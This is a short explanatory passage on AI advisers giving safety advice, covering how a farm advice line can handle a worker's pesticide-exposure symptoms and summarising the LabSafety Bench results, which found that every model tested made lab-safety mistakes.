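Medical questions are harder. Suppose a farm worker feels ill after spraying and asks the adviser what is wrong. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review any advice that interprets an individual's symptoms before they receive it. That makes sense for a diagnosis, but delaying emergency advice could be disastrous. A farm advice line without medical staff could tell the worker to stop work, get away from the chemical and seek urgent help, but it shouldn't attempt a diagnosis.

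A model that is willing to give safety advice may still get it wrong. *LabSafety Bench* (2024) tested 19 models with 765 multiple-choice questions based on American workplace safety rules, and with 404 laboratory scenarios containing possible hazards. Every model made mistakes, and they adapted poorly to complex situations. Extra training substantially improved the smaller models. Today's models are much more capable, but a confident mistake about a spill could still injure students, so a teacher or technician should check an AI tutor's safety advice before any practical lesson.
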